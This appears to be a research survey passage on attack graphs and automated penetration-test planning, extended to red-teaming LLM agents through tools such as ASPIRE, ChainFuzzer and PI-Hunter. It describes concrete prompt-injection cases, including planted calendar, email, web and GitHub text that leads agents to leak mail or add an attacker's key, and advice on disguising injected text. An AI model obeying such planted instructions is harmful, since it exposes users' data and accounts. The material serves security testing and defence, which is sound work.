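The graph above has one node for each fact. In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues (reprinted in Longstaff and Wing, 2004, *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*) instead used one node for each complete state of the network, meaning everything the attacker has gained so far. The three-machine example has nine reachable states.

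Sheyner and colleagues used a model checker, a program that checks every reachable state of a system for violations of a rule, such as "the intruder never controls the database host". An ordinary model checker returns one way of breaking the rule, but they modified theirs to output a graph of all of them. Their first network, with two target hosts and four kinds of attack, had 101 reachable states, and the tool ran in about five seconds. They then added two hosts, four more attacks, several flaws and more flexible firewalls. The new graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build, though the model checking took five minutes.

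State graphs grow quickly because they record every order in which things can happen. If an outside attacker can attack 20 machines directly, in any order, the graph has 2^20 (about a million) states, one for each set of machines the attacker might control. A graph of facts needs only 20 nodes for the same situation.

Replacing states with facts requires assuming that the attacker never loses anything already gained, which is called monotonicity. No action can then prevent another, so the order of independent actions doesn't matter, and a program can keep one growing list of what the attacker has. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) explains that the number of such facts grows only polynomially with the size of the network, while the number of states can grow exponentially.

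Some attacks can make the attacker lose access. If exploiting the workstation's flaw sometimes crashes the workstation, the attacker could lose the route to the database, and would do better to use the stored login first. A monotonic model can't represent the crash, so it can't show why the order matters. It also leaves out a defender who notices the intrusion and changes the passwords. Hoffmann still considers monotonicity a natural assumption, because attackers typically keep access once they have it unless somebody detects the attack, and detection usually ends the attack anyway.

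### Logical rules in MulVAL

MulVAL applies the assumption through 24 logical rules. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there is listening on the network, the attacker can send messages to it, and it has a flaw that outsiders can exploit to gain its privileges. Another rule covers planting a malicious program in a folder from which somebody else will run it. MulVAL combines the rules with facts about the network until nothing new follows, then compares what the attacker can reach with the administrators' access policy.

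Ou and colleagues deliberately kept individual flaws out of the rules. The rules describe general methods of attack and seldom need changing, while facts about flaws come from scanners and a public database, which other people update. This is an early attempt to separate lasting expertise from expertise that quickly goes out of date.

Researchers tried MulVAL on machines that served about 700 users. The scanner found four flaws on the workstations, but only one let an outsider in. The other three required an account on the machine, and the administrators trusted everybody who had one, so they fixed only the first flaw and avoided restarting machines that had been running for months.

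MulVAL analyzed a synthetic network of 2,000 machines in 15.8 seconds, excluding scanning, which took about four minutes per machine but can run in parallel. It can also add hypothetical flaws to test whether a network would withstand them. On 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, it took 12 seconds to try one unknown flaw in each program in turn, and 273 seconds to try every pair.

### Planning languages

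Automated planning, a branch of AI, had developed much the same notation for other purposes. In STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s, an action *a* has a list of conditions, pre(*a*), a list of facts it makes true, add(*a*), and a list of facts it makes false, del(*a*). If the current state *s* contains everything in pre(*a*), the action produces the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

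This removes the deleted facts from *s* and adds the new ones. An attack model is monotonic if every delete list is empty.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard successor. *CVE2AP* (2026), which uses language models to write attack paths in PDDL, describes PDDL's two parts. A domain defines the general actions, with their conditions and effects, and a problem gives the initial facts and the goal for one situation. A planner with no built-in knowledge of computer security can then search for a plan, a sequence of actions leading from the initial state to the goal. In the example above, the table is the domain, and the description of the three machines is the problem.

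Planning researchers first applied this to security in 2005. Hoffmann describes Boddy and colleagues' model of insider attacks, which included physical actions such as looking over somebody's shoulder and later became part of an international planning competition.

#### The planner in Core Impact

In *Attack Planning in the Real World* (2013), Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte connected a planner to Core Impact, a commercial tool that penetration testers use to launch real exploits. The work was first presented in 2010, and Hoffmann reports that Core Security, the company behind the tool, has used planning commercially since that year.

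A conversion program took the requirements and results of each exploit from Core Impact and wrote them as PDDL actions. It wrote the known machines, connections and software as the planning problem. The planner returned a plan, and Core Impact carried it out. The tool had about 700 exploits at the time, and the model included nearly 300 that worked remotely. Each exploit became several actions because its requirements depended on the exact operating system. The model had up to 1,800 actions and was 28,000 lines long. The planner minimised the total running time of the exploits, using an average for each one from the tool's own test records.

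Planners search for one good path without building the whole attack graph, which made larger networks practical. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues quote Lippmann and Ingols (2005), *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*, as finding that most attack graph algorithms had handled only networks of fewer than 20 machines. Their own system planned an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. It also planned attacks of more than 60 steps that passed through 20 machines in succession.

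Lucangeli Obes and colleagues say their approach doesn't need to assume monotonicity, since PDDL can describe an attacker losing access. But Hoffmann points out that the actions in their published model only add access. Each action also moves the attacker from one machine to the next, so with a single target the problem becomes finding the shortest path through a map of the network, which an ordinary route-finding algorithm could do. According to Hoffmann, Core Security used a planner mainly because an existing one saved development time and could handle more complicated actions later. The planner could also produce several plans for a person to compare.

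### Planning without knowing the configuration

A classical planner needs a list of the software on every machine before it can start planning. Core Security's tool therefore scanned the network first and planned for whatever configuration looked most likely. Scanning took time and created a lot of traffic, and the results could still be wrong.

*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2012) models the attacker's uncertainty with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The attacker can't see the true state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Every scan or failed exploit changes the belief. The solution is a policy that chooses the next action based on what the attacker has observed so far.

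In one example, two exploits target different programs on the same machine, but the same memory protection defeats both. The attacker gains 100 for controlling the machine and loses 10 for each attempt. Once a scan has shown that the first program is present, the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, and it is worth trying. If the first exploit has already failed, the memory protection is probably on, and the second exploit's chance falls to about 5%. Its expected value is then −5, so the best policy is to give up on it. Classical planning can't handle this case because it requires knowing whether the protection is on.

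The number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines. If each machine could be in ten conditions, three machines would have 1,000 combined conditions and 100 machines would have 10^100. Sarraute and colleagues therefore solved a separate POMDP for each machine and combined the results, first within groups of connected machines and then across the network. They could compare this with a model of the whole network only for up to six machines. The split version's attacks were 2% worse on average and 14% worse in the worst case. With around 100 machines and 100 exploits, it always finished in under 37 seconds. Hoffmann, one of the three researchers, later wrote that the unsplit model had been infeasible for more than one machine, perhaps meaning machines with a realistic number of exploits.

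| Approach | Largest network reported | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of complete states (Sheyner and colleagues) | 4 machines | 2 hours |
| Logical rules (Ou and colleagues) | 2,000 machines | 15.8 seconds |
| Classical planning (Lucangeli Obes and colleagues) | 480 machines | 25 seconds |
| POMDP of the whole network (Sarraute and colleagues) | 6 machines | not stated |
| Separate POMDP for each machine (Sarraute and colleagues) | about 100 machines | under 37 seconds |

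These times come from different computers and different tasks. MulVAL, for instance, finds everything an attacker can reach, while a planner finds one route to a goal. Still, keeping track of uncertainty clearly took a lot of computing time, and it is less clear that it produced better tests. Sarraute and colleagues left the comparison with the commercial planner for later work, and *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) still described the advantage over classical planning as uncertain.

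Hoffmann also considers a simpler compromise, in which each exploit has a probability of success. A target either has the flaw or doesn't, so retrying an exploit rarely changes the result. A naive version of the model wrongly treats repeated attempts as independent, and Hoffmann fixes this by allowing each exploit only once per machine.

### From ATT&CK to CALDERA

Besides exploits, human attackers know how to explore a network once inside, collect passwords and disguise their activity, often using the system's ordinary tools. The best-known record of these techniques is ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE started in 2013 and compiles from reports of real intrusions.

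ATT&CK has three levels. A tactic is the attacker's immediate purpose, such as getting credentials or moving to another machine. A technique is a general way to achieve that purpose, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. A procedure is the way a particular group or piece of malware has carried out a technique. In the three-machine network, collecting the stored login falls under the credential access tactic, and logging in to the database from the workstation falls under lateral movement.

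ATT&CK gives testers a shared vocabulary and a checklist, but a program can't derive an attack from it because it describes techniques in prose for human readers. The tactics appear in a rough order, from reconnaissance to impact, but real attackers skip some and return to others. An expert reader can infer that logging in to the database requires credentials and that the attacker could get them from the workstation, but the catalogue doesn't state these links in a form a program can use.

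MITRE's researchers wrote the links down for CALDERA, an automated attacker that they described in 2016. They took a selection of ATT&CK techniques for use inside Windows networks and gave each one conditions and effects, along with code to carry it out. CALDERA starts with control of one machine, as if an intruder had already got in. It works in a loop:

1. List the actions whose conditions hold, given what it has learned so far.
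2. Sketch plans that begin with each of these actions, and score them.
3. Carry out the first action of the best plan.
4. Add the results to what it knows, and plan again.

A fixed script that relied on finding a login on the workstation would fail if there were none. CALDERA can look elsewhere, because its knowledge is stored as separate actions and the planner chooses their order. It also avoids most of the computation a POMDP requires, because it replans when it discovers something instead of calculating how likely every possible network is. However, this makes it less able to estimate whether a piece of information is worth the effort of getting it.

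Later versions of CALDERA rely less on elaborate planning. They still tie each action to an ATT&CK technique and pass discovered facts, such as a machine's name or a password, from one action to the next. An action that needs a password can't run until another has found one, so even a simple planner that tries the available actions in order can chain techniques.

### Upkeep, false alarms and missing facts

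Phillips and Swiler predicted in 1998 that maintaining configuration files by hand would be "tedious, time-consuming and error-prone" and could seriously limit their system's usefulness. Automatic scanning and public databases of flaws have removed part of this work, but a database contains only what its maintainers chose to record. MulVAL could reason about 84% of the listed flaws in one version of Linux, but not about flaws that leaked or altered data, because the database didn't specify which data. People still write many action models by hand. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026), which plans attacks on a machine the attacker has already entered, bases its models on its authors' own analysis of how attackers behave.

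A listed flaw may also be harmless in practice. Scanners report flaws that aren't there, and an attack graph built on false reports will contain attacks that can't work. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues dealt with this by including only flaws for which their tool had a working exploit, and then running the plan. Even well-tested exploits sometimes fail, so a plan has to be run to confirm that it works, but this was uncommon. *HARMer* (2020) concluded from a survey of attack planning that only a few of the methods had been built into automated attackers, and that others had never run on a real network.

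The tester's incomplete knowledge of the network was the most persistent problem. Connections between machines change slowly, but users install and update software all the time. Scans also miss things. When Ou and colleagues tried to scan 47 machines around the world, they could install the scanner on only 33, and 29 had responded when they stopped after 15 minutes. A POMDP can represent what the tester doesn't know, but somebody has to supply the initial probabilities. Sarraute and colleagues estimated them from how often users update their programs, and acknowledged that their model of updates wasn't realistic. Three years later, Hoffmann still considered the question "wide open". *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) has a language model fill in the effects of actions during the test.

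For these reasons, a failed search for a plan is weak evidence of safety. If a planner finds no route to the database, there may be no route, or the model may omit a flaw, stored login or connection that a real attacker would find. Hoffmann warns against treating such a result as proof that a network is secure, since no model of a large network can include everything an attacker might use.

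## Can an attack graph be drawn for an LLM agent?

An attack graph for a network needs a list of connections and a list of flaws. For an LLM agent, the connections are easy to list without a scan because the developer knows which tools the agent has and what each one reads or changes. The flaws are harder to list because they depend on how a language model responds to the text that the tools return. The response can change with the wording of that text, and sometimes between two runs on the same text, and nobody has a complete list of the wordings that make an attack succeed.

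### Extending MulVAL to agents

In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) kept the logical rules of network analysis and tried to supply the missing list. They extended MulVAL to applications in which several LLM agents pass work to one another. An analyst describes the application as a set of facts: which agent receives the user's request, which agents exchange data, which can reach the internet or a mail server, what model each agent runs on and which safeguards it lacks.

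Other facts describe each model's weaknesses. They come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues built because LLMs had no equivalent of the public lists of software flaws. They drew its 44 records, which covered 37 model versions, from three papers and their own experiments. Each record gives the attack, the model version, the technique, the tools the model had and, if known, the success rate.

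Rules combine these facts. One rule concludes that agent B is open to "excessive agency", meaning that an attacker can make it do more than its job requires, if four conditions hold:

- agent A is open to prompt injection
- A passes its output to B
- the database lists B's model as open to attacks that send it to a malicious outside source
- B can reach the internet

As in MulVAL, the conclusion can serve as a condition of another rule, and the output is a graph of everything that follows.

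Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The first is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. A malicious link in the travel request leads the research agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the last agent then writes an itinerary that takes the traveller somewhere dangerous. ATAG's graph has one conclusion for each agent: prompt injection, excessive agency and misinformation. The second application sorts and answers email with five agents. An attacker's first email gets the application to reveal its instructions, and a second gets it to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with extracts. For this application, ATAG derived six linked conclusions, ending in the data leak.

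Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack they had demonstrated, but this is a weak test because they had written rules for those same attacks. One rule applies only to an agent that gives in to threats and gets its data from another agent that has fetched a malicious email. MulVAL's rules were much more general. It isn't clear that ATAG would reveal an attack its users hadn't already thought of.

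ATAG also gives each path a risk score, roughly by multiplying the success rates of its steps. One record in the database lists a rate of 64% for an attack on a small Llama model, and two steps at that rate would give 41%. But the rates come from attacks on other applications. Multiplying them also assumes the steps are independent, which they aren't, since a single planted text often has to get past several agents.

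### Filling in the graph by testing

ASPIRE fills in its attack graph by testing the agent instead of relying on a list of known weaknesses. He and colleagues designed it for developers who want to examine their own agents, so its reconnaissance stage has the full tool specifications. ASPIRE uses these to identify where outsiders can leave text, which tools read that text (access tools) and which tools change something (action tools). It derives a list of possible consequences from the action tools, the agent's stored data and any private information the agent could output. It also lists injection methods, both common manipulation tactics and ones an LLM devises for the particular agent.

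These lists give the first version of the graph, in which a typical path is

place of injection → access tool → what the agent sees → planner → action tool → state change

If an attack only changes the agent's answer, the path ends with the answer instead. Besides its test results, every link has a status: untested, supported, blocked, conditional (it holds only in some circumstances) or saturated (more tests are unlikely to reveal anything new).

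ASPIRE outlines each test before writing its text. The outline, called a skeleton, is a triple (C, M, E) of a consequence, a method and an environment, which here means the place of injection. For the office assistant, a skeleton might combine "private mail goes to an outsider", "fake follow-up item" and "calendar entry". A separate component then writes the text to plant in the calendar and an ordinary user request that should lead the assistant to read it. Separating these steps keeps the search from endlessly rewording one message.

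After each test, code checks whether the intended action took place and whether the planted text led to it. If the test failed, an LLM works out where it stopped. He and colleagues wrote instructions for what to change in each case:

| Where the test stopped | What ASPIRE changes |
|---|---|
| The agent never read the planted text | The route, or the user's request |
| The agent read the text but ignored it | The user's request |
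| The agent planned the action but didn't take it | The user's request, so that it permits the agent to finish |
| The agent used made-up details, such as a false order number | The planted text, which now uses real details |
| The agent repeatedly refused on safety grounds | The place of injection |

Suppose the office assistant reads the calendar entry and includes the fake follow-up in its summary of the week, but sends nothing. ASPIRE would mark the link from the calendar to the assistant as supported. It would then leave the text in the calendar and have the user ask the assistant to deal with the follow-ups, not just list them. If the assistant then sends the mail, ASPIRE has confirmed a path, and can try the same trick from an email or a different trick in the calendar. If the assistant keeps refusing because the entry looks suspicious, ASPIRE moves on to the mailbox.

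Two LLM "experts" choose the skeletons. The Explore expert works only on consequences that ASPIRE hasn't achieved yet, while the Exploit expert looks only for other places and methods that lead to consequences ASPIRE has already achieved. The Exploit expert may not repeat a combination that has already worked, since repeating it would raise the success rate without revealing anything new. Each expert can propose up to eight tests in each of eight rounds, so a run has at most 128 tests.

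#### Memory across runs

After a run, ASPIRE looks for turning points, which are decisions that moved the search forward, redirected it, or left it stuck. It records each one as a lesson with five parts: the type of decision, whether the lesson is a recommendation or a warning, when it applies, what happened, and what to do next time. In later runs, ASPIRE retrieves the lessons that match the current state of the graph, but evidence from the new target can overrule them.

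One lesson is to avoid trying other methods in a place where the agent has just refused on safety grounds. All 23 such attempts failed in AgentDojo's Slack environment, and 14 of 22 failed in its banking environment. He and colleagues summarise this as "near-zero conversion", which fits Slack but not banking, where eight attempts apparently succeeded. Both environments also appear in the evaluation, so some of the benefit of memory may come from familiarity with the test material.

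### ASPIRE's results

He and colleagues ran ASPIRE in the four environments of AgentDojo and the three of AgentDyn (GitHub, shopping and everyday life). *AgentDyn* (2026) requires agents to adapt their plans to what they find, so their tool use is harder to predict. In the main experiment, Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash was both the attacker and the target. The table gives the share of executed tests that succeeded, for the full system and for versions that each lack one part.

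| Version of ASPIRE | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.4% | 37.8% |
| Without memory | 45.0% | 32.2% |
| One general-purpose LLM in place of the two experts | 34.7% | 25.2% |
| Without the graph | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each figure is an average over environments. On AgentDojo, results for individual environments ranged from 35.4% in the office workspace to 75.3% in banking. Memory added about seven percentage points on each benchmark, averaged across four attacking models.

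With both experts, ASPIRE found 96 distinct vulnerabilities, each a different combination of consequence, method and place. The Explore expert alone found 81 and the Exploit expert alone found 24, so exploration accounts for most of the variety. The 96 combinations involve 43 consequences but only six methods, so ASPIRE varied what the attacker achieved and where the text was much more than how the text persuaded the agent.

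He and colleagues report that ASPIRE covered 98.4% of access tools. Successful attacks used 25 of the 27 action tools in AgentDojo and 27 of the 63 in AgentDyn, where many actions need several earlier steps. Each vulnerability cost $0.51 to find in AgentDojo and $2.00 in AgentDyn. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the attacker, the cost in AgentDojo fell to $0.23, but only 25.9% of the tests succeeded.

### How much of the gap is due to the graph?

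He and colleagues compared ASPIRE with three testers that don't use a graph. VeriGrey, the fuzzer that uses tool calls as feedback, succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests. AgentXploit, a fuzzer from the developers of AgentVigil, succeeded in at most 0.3%. A free-form attacker, an LLM agent that could freely probe the target and revise its attacks, never succeeded. VeriGrey had worked well against the older Gemini-2.5-Flash, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the low success rates.

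The graph isn't the only difference between these testers and ASPIRE, though. The baselines had to use the benchmarks' fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE writes the user's request. Its instructions forbid mentioning the harmful goal in the request, but they often require the request to ask the agent to decide, update or book something rather than only summarise. For purchases, refunds and changes to a GitHub repository, the request has to give the agent permission to complete the action. A real attacker can't choose the user's request and has to wait for a suitable one.

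Two of ASPIRE's published examples show how much the user's request can affect whether an agent's action counts as a security failure. In one, a user asks the agent to check a GitHub repository for code changes that need processing. A planted comment, made to look like a table of settings, leads the agent to add the attacker's login key to the user's account. The user didn't ask for this, so it is clearly a security failure. In the other, the user asks the agent to look through Slack channels for pending onboarding records and complete the remaining tasks. The attacker has put a false onboarding record in a channel's name, and the agent invites the outsider listed there. The agent should have questioned the source, but the user had arguably asked it to invite the person.

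Requests this open are fairly rare in the fixed benchmark. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's 60 user tasks by how much they leave to the agent. Only 12 leave the choice of action open, 30 leave some details of the action open, and 18 specify everything. An attacker has much more opportunity to disguise an attack as unfinished work in the first group than in the last.

Results under the MELON defence also suggest that the requests mattered. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked, to detect actions that don't depend on the task. It lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo only from 52.4% to 51.0%, as expected if many of the harmful actions depended on the request as well as the planted text. MELON reduced the success rate more on AgentDyn, to 30.6%.

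ASPIRE could also choose its goals, whereas the baselines had to achieve whatever the benchmark specified. It could drop a goal that seemed hopeless and run more tests on variations of what had worked. This is sensible when looking for weaknesses, but it raises the success rate per test, a measure that puts fuzzers at a disadvantage because most of their attempts are expected to fail.

ASPIRE's instructions also give advice on wording. They ban urgent-looking banners and well-known phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions, and they recommend text that resembles ordinary records. This advice encodes attack knowledge, but it is unrelated to the graph.

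The version without the graph scored zero in all seven environments, but this may not settle the matter. The experts' instructions tell them to choose from lists of paths and combinations, and the Exploit expert proposes nothing if its list is empty. Removing the graph may have left the experts without usable input. He et al. don't describe what, if anything, they put in the graph's place.

A fairer test would give VeriGrey the same user requests and goals as ASPIRE, or restrict ASPIRE to the fixed tasks. He and colleagues report neither. Generic search can succeed on fixed tasks, since the attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning broke nearly half of AgentDyn's fixed cases. The graph probably helps ASPIRE, because it records what has failed and where, but the gap between 0.7% and 52.4% is poor evidence of how much it helps.

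### Working backwards from dangerous functions

ASPIRE needs only descriptions of the tools, while *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses their source code to trace how data can move from one tool to the next. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a patch to fix a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let whoever wrote the file run code on the user's machine.

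ChainFuzzer builds such chains backwards from the end. It first looks for tools containing dangerous functions, called sinks, which run commands or code, fetch network addresses, query databases or fill in templates. It keeps only the tools whose inputs can affect what the sink receives. It then links two tools if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, or stores data the other can read later. Many of these links make no sense in practice, so an LLM removes chains that no realistic task would produce.

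ChainFuzzer found 199 tools with sinks and 2,388 possible chains in 20 popular open-source agent applications, which had 998 tools in total. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the chains by hand. Of the 740 links in those chains, 714 were real, and 183 of the chains were entirely correct. A program can evidently draw this part of an attack graph quite accurately.

Getting an agent to follow a chain is harder, even before any attack. ChainFuzzer writes a user request that calls for the tools in order, compares the agent's actual tool calls with the intended chain, and repairs the request where they differ. With the original request, agents running on GPT-5.1 completed the chain in 27% of runs. After the repairs, which changed the wording of the request but not the tools or the possible data flows, they completed it in 95%.

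In its last stage, ChainFuzzer adds the attack text and changes its form if the model refuses it. It confirmed 365 weaknesses in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. Without the stage that finds chains, the total fell to 63, the number of single-tool weaknesses. Testing tools one at a time would therefore miss most of the weaknesses. Wu and colleagues didn't compare ChainFuzzer with a fuzzer that tries combinations of tools without a graph, so the results don't show that the graph beats generic search.

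Only 140 of the 365 weaknesses involve text from outside sources. The other 225 assume a malicious user, such as someone who misuses an agent running on a company's servers. As in ASPIRE, the tester also writes the user's request, so the total is better read as a count of dangerous routes than as an estimate of how often attackers would succeed.

### Reconnaissance and hidden injections

A developer can give a testing program the agent's specifications or source code, but an outside attacker has to discover how the agent works. *Know Your Agent* (Eliav, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers of AI agents should also make these discoveries, as penetration testers do at every step of an intrusion. The paper sets out which facts about an agent are worth extracting, how an attacker would use them, and which weaknesses they help to exploit. Its program probes the agent with only black-box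 access, builds a profile and uses it to write stronger injections. The paper evaluates the program on agent-security benchmarks and a real coding agent. Such a profile would supply some of what ASPIRE reads from the tool specifications, under conditions closer to a real attack.

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the value of a map, though it writes no attacks. It assumes that somebody has already planted malicious text in an agent's mailbox, files or other sources, and tries to find it by writing harmless user requests that make the agent read and display what those sources contain. It first lists the agent's tools and the sources they can reach. It then runs its requests, checks the agent's tool calls and output for signs of an injection, and rewrites the requests accordingly. When it finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that route so that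 the search moves on to others.

The main measure is source recall, the share of compromised sources that the program finds. In one experiment, attacks generated by AgentVigil were hidden in AgentDojo and the agent ran on Gemini-3.1-Pro. PI-Hunter found 83% of the compromised sources, compared with 26% for an LLM agent that explored freely.

Another experiment, with an agent running on Gemini-2.5-Pro, changed only the starting requests. General requests about the agent's field of work led to a source recall of 19%. Recall rose to 35% when the LLM that wrote the requests received a list of all the sources, and to 48% when it wrote separate requests for each source. Feedback had a smaller effect. With the best starting requests, choosing the rewrites at random reduced recall from 48% to 36%.

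This isolates the benefit of knowing the agent's layout far better than ASPIRE's comparison does, because the rest of the search stays the same. The benefit applies only to finding injections, however, since knowing which source to examine doesn't help an attacker write text that the agent will obey.

### What carries over from networks?

The idea of a choke point applies well to LLM agents. Every attack that ends with the office assistant sending mail has to go through its mail tool, so a confirmation prompt there can stop all of these attacks, including those with untested wordings, provided the user reads the prompt. The graph can also show ways around the prompt. If the assistant can invite outsiders to meetings, private data could leave in the text of an invitation, so the invitation tool needs a check as well. Wu and colleagues similarly recommend restricting the dangerous tools themselves,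 for example with a fixed list of addresses that a tool may contact.

Reachability carries over less well. In a network, most machines can't connect directly to most others, which rules out many attacks. An LLM's planner can in principle connect anything the agent reads to any action it can take. ASPIRE counts three places of injection and ten action tools in AgentDojo's office workspace, which makes 30 combinations, and the tool list alone rules out none of them. A graph of possible attacks is therefore not very informative for a single agent with unrestricted tools. It is more useful when developers divide work among agents with different permissions, or when tools accept only certain kinds of data.

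The links are also uncertain, which network links usually aren't. If a planted text makes the assistant send mail in 10% of tests, four tests will all fail 66% of the time (0.9^4), and a 95% chance of at least one success takes 29 tests. ASPIRE has at most 128 tests per run to spread over many combinations, so it may mark a link as blocked after only a few failures. He and colleagues therefore don't treat failed attempts as proof of security.

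Even 29 failures would be evidence about only one text and one user request. A network exploit has a list of conditions and fails if any of them is false, whatever the attacker does. But the link from the calendar to the mail tool exists if any wording would make the assistant send the mail. A single success proves that the link exists, but testers can't rule it out through failures alone, because an untested wording might still work.

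Finally, an attacker of an LLM agent often loses what the attack has gained, whereas MulVAL is built on the assumption that this never happens. Text in an agent's context normally disappears when the session ends, and the agent may start following an injected instruction and then stop. Users can cancel a meeting the agent scheduled or sometimes reverse a payment it made. The assumption fits changes that persist, such as the login key in ASPIRE's GitHub example or a false entry in an agent's long-term memory. Much like an attacker's control of a compromised machine, these last until somebody removes them.

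## How can a catalogue of adversary techniques steer the testing?

A tester can't try every wording that might get the office assistant from its calendar to its mail tool, but could try one wording of each kind if somebody had listed the kinds. Several organisations publish lists of attacks on AI systems, but most of these lists were written for human readers, and they sort attacks quite differently.

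### What the catalogues list

ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, and it also groups techniques under tactics. The May 2026 release had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, and the other two cover getting access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 170 techniques, probably because it includes sub-techniques.

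The total also changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now publishes monthly releases. Many recent additions concern agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques for discovering an agent's tool definitions, taking credentials from its configuration, and getting data out through its tools.

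NIST classifies attacks on generative AI by the attacker's objective and the capability the attacker needs. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications. The August 2026 edition describes an injection by where the text enters, how it spreads and how the attacker encoded it. OWASP also published a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. Damianakis and Psounos left that list out when they compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier classification schemes because it covers risks of agents, not kinds of attack text.

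Suppose a calendar invitation contains text formatted like a system notice. The text presents forwarding some private emails as one of the follow-ups the user requested, and adds that the matter is urgent. The catalogues would label this attack roughly as follows.

| Catalogue | What it sorts by | Labels for the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Objective and capability | Privacy compromise, by an attacker who controls something the model reads |
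| OWASP (LLM applications) | Delivery, spread and encoding | Indirect injection in tool output, single-shot, plain text |
| ATLAS | Stage of the attack | Indirect prompt injection, agent tool invocation, exfiltration through a tool |
| PIAtlas | Construction of the text | Structural spoofing, social engineering, instruction manipulation |

If the attacker wanted the assistant to delete the emails instead, NIST's objective and the last ATLAS label would change. If the attacker replaced the fake notice with flattery, only the PIAtlas labels would change. PIAtlas is therefore the only one of the four that helps much in finding out which wordings the assistant obeys.

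### What does a search program need from a catalogue?

A program that uses a catalogue to decide what to try next needs all the entries to describe the same kind of thing, although a person can work with a mix of goals, routes and wordings. ATLAS has separate techniques for prompt injection (delivery), jailbreaking (a goal) and prompt obfuscation (mostly wording). If one encoded message on a web page got a model to break its safety rules, it could count towards all three, and a tester that had run nothing else would report three techniques covered.

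Entries on the same axis can also overlap, in which case the program uses part of its budget to test the same idea twice. Entries must also be concrete enough to act on. An LLM can't work out what to write from the instruction "use indirect prompt injection", but "imitate an error message from a tool" gives it a starting point.

### How PIAtlas divides up attack texts

PIAtlas classifies attacks only by how their text is constructed. Damianakis and Psounis derived its six classes from the model's decisions rather than from known attacks. In their simplified account, a model makes six decisions before it acts on an instruction it has found. It reads the text, identifies where it came from, ranks the instruction against those it already has, judges whether the reasons offered are good enough, decides whether the request suits the situation, and chooses a form for its answer. Each decision depends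 on a different part of the text, and each part corresponds to one class.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | Cancelling earlier instructions, adding a step to the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 5 | Invented conversation turns, counterfeit tool results |
| Obfuscation | Legibility | 8 | Encoding, splitting the text into pieces |
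| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | Claims of authority, urgency |
| Scenario framing | The situation | 4 | Personas, fiction |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | 3 | Dictating the opening words, forbidding a refusal |

The 34 techniques have 131 sub-techniques, the forms a technique takes in real attacks. For instance, a fake tool result can look like a status message or an error.

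The classes apply to pieces of text, so one attack can belong to several classes. Written rules settle borderline cases. A claim of authority in ordinary prose is social engineering, but the same claim made with a fake system tag is structural spoofing. Text hidden from human readers in a web page's comments isn't obfuscation, because the model still receives it as ordinary text.

Damianakis and Psounis call their choice of six classes a heuristic. They would add a class only for attacks that work through some other part of the text, don't fit as a technique within an existing class, recur in at least three independent sources and need a different kind of defence. They checked the six classes against 1,488 categories from the 44 earlier schemes. Of these, 779 fitted at least one class, the rest described something other than how an attack is constructed, and none needed a seventh class. This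 is weaker support than it appears to be, because any text that fails the tests for the other five classes is counted as instruction manipulation.

### Which classes do the benchmarks exercise?

Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets, totalling 868,374 records, to see how often each class occurs. Nearly half the records were exact duplicates, which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. About 94% of these come from competitions, and most didn't work. In the two competitions with published results, about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded.

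They then had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 attack templates, which are attack texts with the attacker's specific request removed. One of the researchers labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with the model on the complete set of classes for 87% of the 300 but on the complete set of techniques for only 56%. Coverage counted by class is therefore fairly dependable, but coverage counted by technique will contain a lot of labelling noise.

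The table gives the percentage of templates that use each class in four agent benchmarks and in LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant that had several defences. ASB is short for Agent Security Bench.

| Source | Instruction | Spoofing | Obfuscation | Social | Scenario | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
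| AgentDojo | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| LLMail-Inject | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

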